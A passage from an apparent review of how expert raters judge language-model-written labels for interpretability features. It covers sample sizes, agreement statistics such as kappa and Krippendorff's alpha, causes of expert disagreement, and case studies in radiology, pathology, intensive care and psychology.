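The same supplement suggests that a human study is worthwhile only with at least about 100 ratings per label, because SigLIP alone was at least as accurate with fewer. Combining human ratings with SigLIP worked best between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone worked best above 1,000. These thresholds come from error-prone raters and everyday images, which SigLIP handles well. Specialists should be worth using with far fewer ratings when they judge concepts that the model handles poorly, but nobody seems to have measured the threshold for them.

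Extra raters also bring diminishing returns. In the simulations of *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which concern people marking objects in images, agreement scores rose steeply with the first few raters and little beyond six to eight. Few studies could get that many specialists for each label. To estimate the accuracy of a whole set of labels, it is usually better to rate more labels with fewer raters per label. Four clinicians rating the same 30 labels produce 120 ratings. The same number of ratings would cover 100 labels if 90 were rated once and ten were rated by three people to measure agreement. Labels should go to raters at random, so that a strict rater doesn't get all the labels of one kind.

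The analysis has to account for which rater gave each rating. Someone who is strict about one label will probably be strict about the next, so four clinicians who each rate 30 labels do not give 120 independent judgments. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for one set of toxic comments rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for who gave each rating.

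Specialists' time is most useful on labels that will influence a decision about patients and on doubtful labels, such as those with conflicting automatic scores or a neighbouring ontology term that scores nearly as well. But if specialists review only doubtful labels, the study can't estimate how many of the others are wrong. Suppose automatic checks flag 40 of 200 labels. A specialist reviews all 40 and finds 24 wrong, then reviews a random 30 of the other 160 and finds 3 wrong. The estimated total is 24 + 160 × 3/30 = 40 wrong labels. Reviewing only the flagged labels would have found 24 of them.

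Automatic checks can also find raters' mistakes. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviewed cases selected mainly because the annotators and a language model disagreed. The annotators' tags were nearly always right, but for many categories they had missed about half of the cases. This selection exaggerates how often people miss things, because misses are more common among disagreements. A specialist who sorts hundreds of notes will still overlook some, so it is worth having her recheck the notes on which she and the scorer disagree.

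### How much a small sample can show

If specialists approve 27 of 30 randomly chosen labels, the best estimate of the share they would approve overall is 90%, but the uncertainty is large. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of labels and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Approved | 95% interval |
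|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 270 of 300 | 86% to 93% |

With 30 labels, the result is compatible with an error rate anywhere from one in thirty to one in four. In the example with 200 labels, finding 3 errors among 30 unflagged labels implies a total of about 30 to 65 wrong labels. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the raters are too lenient, they will underestimate the error rate, and a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting that bias.

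Comparisons between two labelling methods need fewer features if both methods label the same ones. Suppose method A labels 27 of 30 features correctly and method B labels 23 correctly. Only A is right on five features, and only B is right on one. The other 24 don't distinguish the methods. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time, so the study hasn't shown that A is better. With 60 features and a split of ten to two, that probability would be 4%.

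## Measuring disagreement among experts

A cardiologist's approval of 27 out of 30 labels is informative about the labels only if other cardiologists would approve mostly the same ones. Researchers can check this by having several specialists approve or reject the same labels. They can also have the specialists judge whether each of the same inputs, such as X-rays, shows the concept in a label. No study can establish that a feature detects pneumonia if specialists can't agree on which X-rays show it.

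### Kappa and its relatives

The share of items on which two raters agree is easy to calculate, but it flatters raters who give nearly everything the same answer. Two people who each approve 90% of labels at random would still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. Kappa suits two raters and unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more raters.

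Weighted kappa is for ordered ratings, such as the 1-to-5 scale that Yeo and colleagues gave their clinicians. It treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

In weighted kappa, Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater put in category i and the second in category j, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that pair of categories. With the common choice wᵢⱼ = (i − j)², a gap of four points is penalized 16 times as heavily as a gap of one. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when exact matches are not that common. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) compares a system's prostate cancer grades with reference grades on a six-step scale. The grades matched exactly on 58% of biopsies and were within one step on 88%, and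 weighted kappa was 0.78.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It allows any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered or unordered answers, so it fits a study in which each specialist rates only some of the labels.

Gwet's AC has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no answers, pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers. AC1 is for unordered categories and AC2 is for ordered ones. Both are meant for items that nearly always get the same answer. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) uses them because six of the things its raters looked for were present in at least 85% of cases under some conditions.

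### When raters agree on 87% of labels and kappa is 0.26

Suppose two specialists each approve 27 of 30 labels, and both approve the same 25.

| | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A approves | 25 | 2 |
| A rejects | 2 | 1 |

They agree on 26 of 30, so pₒ is 0.867. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and

κ = (0.867 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.26

Alpha is almost the same, at 0.27. AC1 is 0.84, because its chance agreement is only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

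Kappa is low (0.26) because the specialists hardly agree on which labels are bad. Of the five labels that either specialist rejected, both rejected only one. AC1 is high (0.84) because they agree that most labels are fine. This is some evidence that the set is broadly acceptable, but the low kappa is a concern for anyone who wants to find the bad labels and discard them. It's best to publish the four counts so that readers can calculate either statistic.

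Kappa is also unstable in small samples like this one. If the specialists had both approved 26 labels and both rejected two, kappa would have been 0.63. If each had approved only 15 of the 30 labels and they had still agreed on 26, it would have been 0.73. Many medical papers describe kappa in words taken from Landis and Koch. *Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling* reproduces their scale, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". On that scale, 26 agreements out of 30 can be fair or substantial, depending on how many labels the specialists approve.

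In real data, too, raw agreement can be high while chance-corrected agreement is much lower. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, two coders judged how well pairs of medical terms matched. They agreed on 89% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.49. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people apply yes-or-no categories from 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the answers were yes. Raw agreement in those four was above 85%, but alpha was below 0.45.

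### How far doctors agree on the concepts in labels

The largest recent source on radiologists is *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), a collection of spoken chest X-ray readings by 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The paper calculates Fleiss' kappa for each finding on 22,712 images that at least two people had read independently.

| Finding | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.92 |
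| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.90 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.89 |
| Fracture | 0.70 |
| Consolidation (airspace filled with fluid or other material) | 0.61 |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 |
| Pleural other | 0.23 |

Rarity can lower kappa, as it did for rejected labels in the example, but Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear definitions. Fractures are rare in these images, and readers still agreed on them fairly well. "Pleural other" is also rare, but it combines thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring, which readers tend to name separately. This comparison shows that rarity alone doesn't produce a low kappa, but it is weaker evidence that unclear definitions do, because nobody rewrote a definition and measured agreement again. The study also extracted the findings from free speech, so some of the disagreement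 may be about which findings were worth mentioning. Kappa rose modestly with experience, from 0.68 among the most junior residents to 0.79 among senior radiologists.

High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Readers agreed almost perfectly with each other on pneumothorax, but mentioned it in only 55% of the cases where the original hospital report did.

Pathologists' grading of prostate cancer is another well-studied case. They assign Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5 according to the shape of the glands and combine them into Grade Groups from 1 to 5. In one of Zafeiriou and colleagues' datasets, weighted kappa between pairs of the three pathologists ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. The review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* cites a study of 23 specialists in which weighted kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.73.

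A feature label is more likely to name a structure than an overall grade, and experts can agree less about structures. *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4* reports an alpha of 0.63 for Grade Groups but 0.51 for whether a tumour has cribriform (sieve-like) or intraductal growth. Experts agree more on broad categories. In *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, six specialists reached a kappa of 0.9 on whether there was any cancer and 0.7 on whether it was in Grade Groups 3 to 5.

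### Does a shared vocabulary remove disagreement?

Experts can disagree even when they must choose terms from an ontology, so vague wording is not the only cause of disagreement. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) asked two rheumatologists to follow written guidelines and assign SNOMED CT terms to diagnoses from hospital letters. Their choices matched exactly for 73% of the entries that both coded. The match rate was 82% for entries with a single finding and 8% for entries with several.

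Most mismatches were close. In 95% of cases, the two sets of terms were on average no more than three links apart in the ontology. A panel of clinicians, which included both coders, rated only about 2% of the human choices unacceptable. But distance in the ontology is a rough guide to how serious a mismatch is. The panel rejected "disorder of colon" for "mild colitis", although it is one link from the right term. About three in ten of the choices rated merely "acceptable" were more than three links away.

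Other studies of SNOMED CT found less agreement. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, two annotators and a reference standard all matched on 21.6% of text segments, a stricter test than comparing two people. That paper cites an earlier study in which three professional coding companies agreed on 33% of concepts, and another in which three physicians agreed on 44% or 53%, depending on which program they searched with. An ontology can therefore add a cause of disagreement, because people choose from the terms their search shows them.

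Gene Ontology curators differ too, though mainly in what they leave out. Camon, Barrell and colleagues (2005), in *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA*, had a second curator annotate 30 papers without seeing the first curator's terms. Of the terms, 39% matched exactly, 19% were broader or narrower versions of the other curator's choice, and 43% had no such relation to it. When the curators went through the results together, they judged 94% of the terms correct and estimated that a curator finds 72% of the valid terms in a paper. Omissions on that scale could explain nearly all of the mismatch. If two curators each find 72% of the terms and miss the others independently, the terms they share make up

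0.72² / (1 − 0.28²) = 0.56

of all those that either finds, close to the 58% that were the same or related.

Two terms may also describe the same thing when neither is a broader version of the other. *Accelerating annotation of articles via automated approaches* gives examples of curators describing one experiment with terms from completely different parts of the Gene Ontology. The researchers therefore grouped equivalent terms by hand before counting agreement. A study that counts only exact matches between an automated label and an expert's term will make the label look worse than it is.

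### Why experts disagree

Sometimes the evidence doesn't contain the answer, as with the type of shock in the intensive-care example. The chest X-ray readers hedged in 44% of their accounts of good-quality images and 84% of their accounts of poorer ones.

If experts disagree because a definition is unclear, a better definition should help, whereas more evidence won't. For one political science category, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding instructions with explicit rules on what to include and exclude, then classified the same 100 texts again. Alpha among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had written the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before, which probably helped. However, their agreement with most of the recent language models, which had only the written rules, also improved.

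Two experts can also both be right at different levels of detail, as when one writes "shock" and the other "cardiogenic shock". *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes this among lexicographers choosing word meanings from WordNet, who disagreed most where WordNet divides meanings more finely than the task needs. Language models had trouble with the same items. Counting parent and child terms as matches shows how much of the disagreement comes from differences in detail. In the rheumatology letters, accepting terms one link apart raised agreement from 73% to 81%.

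Schools of practice and personal habits cause disagreements that are stable over time. In *Low level of interobserver concordance in assessing histological subtype and tumor grade*, seven pathologists graded 207 penile tumours with a kappa of only 0.23. Two of them graded the tumours twice and agreed with their own earlier grades at 0.94 and 0.91. One pathologist put 2% of the tumours in the lowest grade, while another put 34% in it. The pathologists disagreed because they consistently applied different thresholds, not because they were careless. Del-Pinto and colleagues also mention a department's "local culture" as an influence on coding. Raters from a single hospital may therefore agree more than specialists in general would.

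The remaining source of disagreement is plain error, such as when a coder in the Swedish study overlooked the word "acute" in "acute otitis media". Averaging out errors with extra ratings is expensive with specialists, unlike with crowd workers, but a specialist will usually correct an error when somebody points it out. Discussion is a poor way to measure error, though. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders agreed on 47% of 187 concepts at first and on all of them after discussion. Some of that gain may have come from one coder giving way to the other, so a study should keep and report the first answers.

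### Judging automated labels against experts' agreement

Suppose a feature fires on exactly the X-rays in which one radiologist sees pneumonia. The label "pneumonia" is then perfect by her standards, but a second radiologist will agree with the feature only as often as with the first radiologist. In *CheXthought*, that would mean a kappa of around 0.30. The same kappa would be a clear failure for "pneumothorax", on which radiologists agree more closely. An automated label's agreement with experts is therefore meaningful only when compared with the experts' agreement with one another, preferably on the same inputs.

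Zafeiriou and colleagues made this comparison for their grading system. On slide images from one scanner, the system's weighted kappa with the three pathologists was 0.75 to 0.80, about the same as the pathologists' kappa with each other. On images of the same slides from another scanner, the system's kappa fell to between 0.63 and 0.73. The pathologists' grades had not changed, so the drop came from the system or the scans.

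A model's ratings have to be compared with those of individual experts rather than with an average. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support on three qualities, and their weighted kappa on the hardest one was 0.40. A language model's kappa with the average of their ratings was 0.65. Averaging removes some of each expert's idiosyncrasies and makes the target easier to match, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that the model outperformed the experts.

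Matching the experts also means little when they barely agree with each other. Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026), in *Beyond frequency measures*, asked specialists in language processing which terms in their field had changed meaning. Mean kappa between the specialists was 0.31, and three language models agreed with the main specialist at 0.38 to 0.41. If a feature label depends on a concept that experts apply this inconsistently, the concept needs a better definition before the label can be tested.

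### What a majority vote hides

Studies often settle disagreements among experts by majority vote and treat the result as the truth. This works when the disagreements come from independent mistakes. But *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), drawing on earlier work about annotators in general, argues that disagreement among experts can be part of what a study should measure, and that voting can erase it.

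Three pathologists might judge whether tissue regions are cribriform, with equal numbers of regions receiving zero, one, two and three "yes" votes. A majority vote records the first two groups as "no" and the last two as "yes". A feature whose activation rises in proportion to the share of "yes" votes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) matches the pathologists' judgment exactly, including their disagreement, but its correlation with the majority vote is only 0.89. A feature whose activation is 0 for the first two groups and 1 for the last two gets a perfect score, although it doesn't distinguish borderline regions from obvious ones. If the pathologists disagree because they belong to two schools with different thresholds, the majority vote also makes the larger school's threshold the definition of cribriform.

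One alternative is to report a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting every ambiguous item as a no for the lower bound and as a yes for the upper bound. If specialists find 70 of 100 labels clearly right, 12 clearly wrong and 18 open to argument, the share of correct labels is between 70% and 88%. A wide range suggests that the definitions need work.

### Where language models disagree, experts do too

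Finding ambiguous items normally takes several experts. Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement among 13 language models classifying the same texts was a cheaper signal of ambiguity. For two of their political science studies, they selected the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, and gave them to five specialists in the relevant subjects. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping.

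The drop is large, but it comes from 40 texts chosen from the extremes, and none of them were medical. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) supports the idea with 825 utterances that experts had already labeled. Three language models labeled each one, and their majority label was less accurate the more they disagreed. Labels varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same company. Asking a model to imitate particular experts produced little variation.

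A researcher could have several models judge whether a feature's label fits each test input, then send the inputs they disagree on to specialists. The specialists should also see some inputs the models agree on, because models can share a mistake. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, reported a kappa of 0.17 between human annotators and 0.60 between two leading models from different companies. The models may have shared an interpretation of the task that the human annotators did not.

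### Training features on divided opinions

Researchers can also include expert disagreement in the training data, as Zafeiriou and colleagues did. They first trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the internal state of a pathology model as it processed prostate biopsies. They then trained it further on 812 small tissue samples from *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025). Three pathologists had independently outlined structures such as cribriform glands in these samples.

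For each structure and each small patch of tissue, the target was the share v of the three readers who had marked it. The SAE's features had to produce a prediction p that minimised

−[v log p + (1 − v) log(1 − p)]

This loss term is lowest when the prediction p equals v, the fraction of readers who marked the patch, so a patch that two of three readers marked pulls the prediction towards 0.67 instead of 1. Training also penalised using many features for one structure. At the end, 69 features had names, covering six structures between them, and the other 1,979 were unnamed.

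As with ProtSAE, the most informative tests use evidence other than the labels that shaped the features. The researchers combined the features for three structures that define Gleason pattern 5 and compared them with six pathologists' maps of 101 new samples. The AUROC ranged from 0.846 to 0.919 across pathologists, compared with 0.540 to 0.968 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same outlines. The separate scores show that the features don't match only one pathologist's habits, which a single score against a majority vote would not have shown.

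The study tested whether the named features play a role in grading by removing them from the input to a second network that grades the tissue. Removing the features for each pattern eliminated 98% of the network's predictions of pattern 3, 49% for pattern 4 and 90% for pattern 5. As a control, the researchers removed 20 random sets of unnamed features for each pattern, matched for number and how often they fired, and none had nearly as large an effect. The named features are concentrated in tumours, where they carry 42% of the total activation, compared with 12% in other tissue, so unnamed features with the same concentration would have been a stricter control. About half of the pattern 4 predictions survived, so the network must also use unnamed features to identify that pattern.

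These results support the feature names more strongly for Gleason patterns than for single structures. Of the 24 features named for cribriform glands, 20 responded most to those glands. Only one of the five named for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside glands) responded most to comedonecrosis, because most features in that set also belong to the set for another pattern 5 structure that often occurs alongside it. Three other outlined structures had no usable set of features because too few patches had marks from at least two readers.

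## What studies with experts have found

Specialists have judged automated labels in only a handful of studies, and most are small. In Zafeiriou and colleagues' study, the names of the prostate features came from pathologists' own outlines, so we can learn little from them about how well software chooses names by itself. Radiologists recognised distended bowel in a *Glyph* feature, but they were supplying a meaning that the software had missed rather than checking a label.

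Cost is an obvious reason for the shortage. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) trained SAEs on a language model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes, and designed automated measures to reduce the need for expensive expert annotation. They linked each feature to the words that activated it most and to the codes whose probability fell most when they ablated it. One measure tested these links on common words such as "and", which the coding model sometimes treats as important for no visible reason. For each such word, they looked up the most active features and checked whether the predicted code was among the ten codes linked to any of them. They found a match for 91% of the words. An "and" next to "wound", for example, activated a feature for failure of wound healing. The links fit the model's own predictions, but the measure involves no human judgment, so it can't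 show that a clinical coder would accept them.

### Thirty intensive-care labels

Yeo and colleagues asked four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, to rate feature labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had labeled the 479 features that were active in more than 1% of intensive-care stays, and the clinicians rated a stratified random sample of 30 labels. Their average ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40 out of 5. Of the 120 ratings, 59 were 5 ("accurate and clinically meaningful"), 35 were 4, 18 were 3 ("vaguely correct but imprecise"), 8 were 2 ("partially related but misleading") and none were 1.

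The clinicians, who had seen only what the explainer saw, therefore found the typical label good. They agreed much less about which labels were good. Weighted kappa between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.11 to 0.47, and their ratings of the same label differed by 0.77 points on average. Randomly shuffling each clinician's ratings across the labels would give an average difference of about 0.97, so the actual ratings were only about a fifth closer together than chance.

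Kappa was low partly because most ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little variation for raters to agree about. The low kappa makes one clinician's ratings a poor basis for deciding which labels to discard, but it doesn't invalidate the high averages. The paper's table lists four raters, while its text counts 16 labels that "all three raters" scored at 4 or above. Including a fourth rater could lower that number but not raise it. So at most 16 of the 30 labels, just over half, got a 4 or 5 from every rater, although 78% of the individual ratings were that high.

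According to the paper, clinicians gave only eight ratings of 2, spread across six labels, so most of those labels received a 2 from just one clinician. One common complaint was that a label named a cause that the variables behind the feature couldn't establish, as with "Cardiogenic Shock". Doctors need other evidence, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart, to determine whether shock is cardiogenic. A clinician could reasonably give this label a 4 if they read it loosely, as shock that might be cardiac, or a 2 if they read it as a diagnosis. Some of the model's 135 variables are relevant to the cause, including troponin, a blood test for heart damage, so access to the full record might have resolved some of these disputes.

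The other common complaint was that some protective features, which are more active in patients who survive, had reassuring labels even though the example stays showed mixed courses. A low odds ratio for death may have biased the explainer toward more positive labels than the measurements justified.

The examples can also lack the data needed to check a label fully. The feature labeled "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability" gives weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, but none of the example stays included a measurement of it. The stays had many normal blood pressure readings, so the label is probably fair, but no clinician could tell from the examples what NT-proBNP contributed.

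The ratings don't cover features active in 1% of stays or fewer, which make up more than half of the SAE's 1,280 features and probably include those for many unusual conditions. The ratings also apply only to one trained SAE. When Yeo and colleagues retrained the whole system and paired up similar features, 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, but the paired features' activity across patients had an average correlation of only 0.41. A label that clinicians had approved would therefore need checking again after retraining.

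### The same clinicians on whole explanations

The four clinicians also compared written explanations of 50 predictions. A language model wrote two explanations for each patient. One was based on the five most important features and their labels, and the other on the individual measurements ranked highest by integrated gradients, a standard way of estimating how much each input affects a prediction. When the clinicians judged how well the explanations identified clinical concepts, their majority vote favoured the feature-based explanation in 39 cases and the other in 4, with 7 ties.

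Individual clinicians hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 for clinical concepts, 0.18 for usefulness in deciding what to do next, and −0.06 for faithfulness to the analysis behind the explanation. Yeo and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how readily clinicians called a tie. On faithfulness, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none.

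Even with ties excluded, two clinicians agreed on clinical concepts only 68% of the time. Because each clinician favoured the feature-based explanations overall, they would have agreed about 64% of the time from those general preferences alone. The panel's overall preference is believable, but there is little sign that the clinicians agreed about which patients the feature-based explanation was better for.

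Much of that preference may have come from the labels. When GPT-4o judged the same 50 pairs on clinical concepts, the feature-based explanations won 33 to 15. After the researchers removed the labels and their descriptions, the result was 24 to 23. A persuasive but wrong label could presumably have a similar effect, so label errors are more serious in explanations that doctors read.

### Predicting where a feature fires

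Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested whether clinicians could use labels to predict when features fire, rather than asking them whether the labels looked right. Their SAE, built for medical document search, has 3,072 features, with at most 64 active on any one text. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma wrote the labels. Five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the company that ran the study, read 30 passages along with feature labels and rated on a four-point scale whether the feature would fire. The features fired on 15 of the passages. The clinicians' average rating was correct for 27 of the 30 and had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual activity.

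This is a strong result, but the labels were unusually good. The researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, about the top 2 or 3% of those they scored. Across all the scored features, MedGemma's own predictions had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the true activity. The clinicians' figure of 0.81 came from higher-scoring features and was calculated by pooling all the passages, so comparing it with 0.44 can't establish whether doctors use labels better than the model does.

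Averaging five people's answers also raises accuracy. If five readers were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 90% of the time. A single doctor using one of these labels might therefore do noticeably worse than 27 out of 30.

In all three of their errors, the clinicians predicted that the feature would be inactive on a passage where it was active. Labels that are too narrow would produce this pattern, and some of the paper's examples look too narrow. A feature labeled "pandemic impact" is active on the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" Another, labeled "venous thromboembolism prevention" (preventing blood clots in the veins), is active on an abstract about preventing Alzheimer's disease. These features probably respond to impact and prevention more generally, so a doctor relying on either label would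 wrongly predict that the feature was inactive on these texts.

The study found no false alarms, but it used only 15 inactive passages, so this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. An average feature in this SAE fires on only about 2% of texts, so even a 5% rate would produce more false alarms than correct picks in ordinary use. The study also made the task easier by counting a passage as active only if the feature was among the 20 strongest on it. This excluded weaker activations, which are often harder to predict from a label.

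The labels were also less accurate on other collections of medical text. MedGemma wrote them from academic papers, and its average correlation fell from 0.44 on that collection to between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. A hospital that wanted to use the labels on its own documents would have to test them there, though the drop doesn't mean that doctors would do equally badly.

### Three psychologists and 723 candidate features

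The largest comparison of specialists with a language model comes from psychology. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features of a language model that control the five main personality traits psychologists use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They began with pairs of sentences, one showing how a person high in a trait reacts to a situation and the other how a person low in it reacts to the same situation. If a feature fired much more often on one kind of reaction than on the other, they treated it as a candidate for that trait and used the trait as its label.

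Next, they steered the model with each candidate at several strengths and collected its answers to open questions. A second language model, Qwen3-235B, judged whether the answers were coherent and had clearly changed in line with the trait, with instructions to reject a feature if unsure. Three psychologists independently judged the same 723 candidates, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

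The model kept 286 features and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Psychologists keep | Psychologists reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejects | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The psychologists therefore upheld 103 of the model's 286 choices, or 36%, while the model found 103 of their 138, or 75%. The two agreed on 505 of the 723 features, or 69.8%. Given how many features each side kept, chance alone would produce agreement of

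(286/723) × (138/723) + (437/723) × (585/723) = 0.565

so that

κ = (0.698 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.31

Zhang and colleagues report the 75% and conclude that language models are useful assistants but still need human oversight. The 36% is much stronger evidence for that oversight. The psychologists rejected nearly two-thirds of the features on the model's list, so anyone who used it without checking would be working mostly with rejected features.

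Disagreement among the psychologists can't account for this, because their Fleiss' kappa before any discussion averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. The model was more lenient, making 286 choices to the psychologists' 138, but it must also have judged some of the answers differently. If it had only applied the same standard with a lower threshold, its choices would have included all 138 of the psychologists', and kappa would have been 0.53. Instead, it missed 35 of them.

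The model could still save time as a first filter. If the psychologists had reviewed only the 286 features it chose, they would have read 60% fewer features and missed a quarter of the good ones. That may suit someone who needs a few working features for each trait, but not someone who wants to know how many there are.

This study tests the claim about a feature's role, because the judges looked at how steering affected the model's answers. One candidate feature for conscientiousness fired on 88% of the sentences about conscientious reactions and 10% of the others, so the trait reasonably describes when it fires. A psychologist asked only about firing might well have approved this feature, but at every steering strength the model gave nearly the same answer about staying calm and focused.

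Such a difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does may be common. *From Input to Output* compared what activates features of the language model Gemma 2 with what those features promote in its output. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both. Some of these differences are small, as when a feature activates on cats and promotes words such as "cute".

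### What blood-cell specialists recognised

*CytoSAE* (Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues) trained an SAE on the internal state of a model that reads microscope images of blood cells. The SAE has 49,152 features, about 3,000 of which are strongly active when they fire. A specialist in blood-cell appearance with about 15 years' experience reviewed 50 features sampled from this group. The specialist recognised, among other things, eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) with large granules and abnormal lymphocytes with a flower-shaped nucleus.

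The specialist named the features unaided, so the test shows that some features have a meaning an expert can recognise, but not that software can find the right name. Dasdelen and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 features were meaningful. They used only one specialist for this review, so we don't know whether a second would have recognised the same things.

A second review came closer to testing automated labels. The researchers compared two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 50 features for each that were more active in that subtype than in the other. In effect, the software had labelled these features as typical of a subtype. Experts then judged whether each feature showed a recognisable characteristic of its subtype. They upheld 32 of the 50 labels for CBFB::MYH11 but only 10 of the 50 for PML::RARA.

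The gap is too large to be due to chance, and some of the accepted features suggest a reason for it. Most of those for CBFB::MYH11 showed large, immature cells of a particular type. Those for PML::RARA showed immature cells with granules, but also signs of anaemia, such as sparse red blood cells. Many patients with other leukaemias are anaemic too. A feature can therefore be more common in one group of patients without showing anything specific to their disease.

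Experts were not reliably more likely to uphold features that differed more between the subtypes. They upheld five of the ten highest-ranked features for CBFB::MYH11 and 27 of the other 40. For PML::RARA, they upheld four of the top ten and six of the other 40. A researcher who showed experts only the top ten would have concluded that the two subtypes were about equally recognisable.

A feature that experts reject may still be meaningful. A simple classifier that used only counts of active features identified the four leukaemia subtypes and healthy donors about as well as a full deep-learning system, with a weighted F1 of 0.83. Some of the rejected features may reflect real differences between the diseases that specialists have no name for, while others may reflect differences in how laboratories prepared the slides. Specialists can only report what they recognise, so researchers would need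 to test the features on patients from other hospitals to tell the two kinds apart.

### How the results compare with everyday language

Studies of general language models report closer agreement. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers who knew SAEs well rated descriptions of how 40 features link their inputs to their outputs. One agreed with a language model's pass-or-fail decisions on 38 features (95.0%) and the other on 37 (92.5%), so they disagreed with each other on at most five. In *C²R*, people who used labels to predict where features fire gave the same answer as the scorer model 97.3% of the time.

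| Study | Raters | Task and sample | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues, labels | Four clinicians | Rate 30 labels from 1 to 5 | Means 4.07 to 4.40; pairwise kappa 0.11 to 0.47 | No deliberately wrong labels for comparison |
| Yeo and colleagues, explanations | The same four | Choose between explanations for 50 patients | 39 to 4 for labeled features on clinical concepts; kappa 0.04 | Tests whole explanations, not single labels |
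| Bouchacourt and Brison | Five clinicians | Predict firing on 30 passages | 27 correct after averaging | Features drawn from the 60 best-scoring |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three psychologists | Judge the effect of steering 723 features | 36% of the model's choices upheld; kappa 0.31 with the model | Tests effects, not firing |
| Dasdelen and colleagues | Blood-cell experts | Judge 100 features linked to two leukaemia subtypes | 42 upheld | No written labels to judge |
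| *From Input to Output* | Two SAE researchers | Rate descriptions of 40 features | 95.0% and 92.5% agreement with a model | Raw agreement on a small sample |
| *C²R* | Three people | Predict firing, 450 times each, for 30 features | 97.3% agreement with a model | Raw agreement, which mostly inactive texts would inflate |

The last column of results mixes different measures, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A raw agreement of 97.3% isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.31. The psychologists' raw agreement with their model was 70%, still well below the general-language figures. The clinicians' 27 of 30 compares people's judgments with the feature's real activity. This differs from agreement with a model, since people and a model can agree on a prediction and both be wrong about the feature.

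### What may explain the gap

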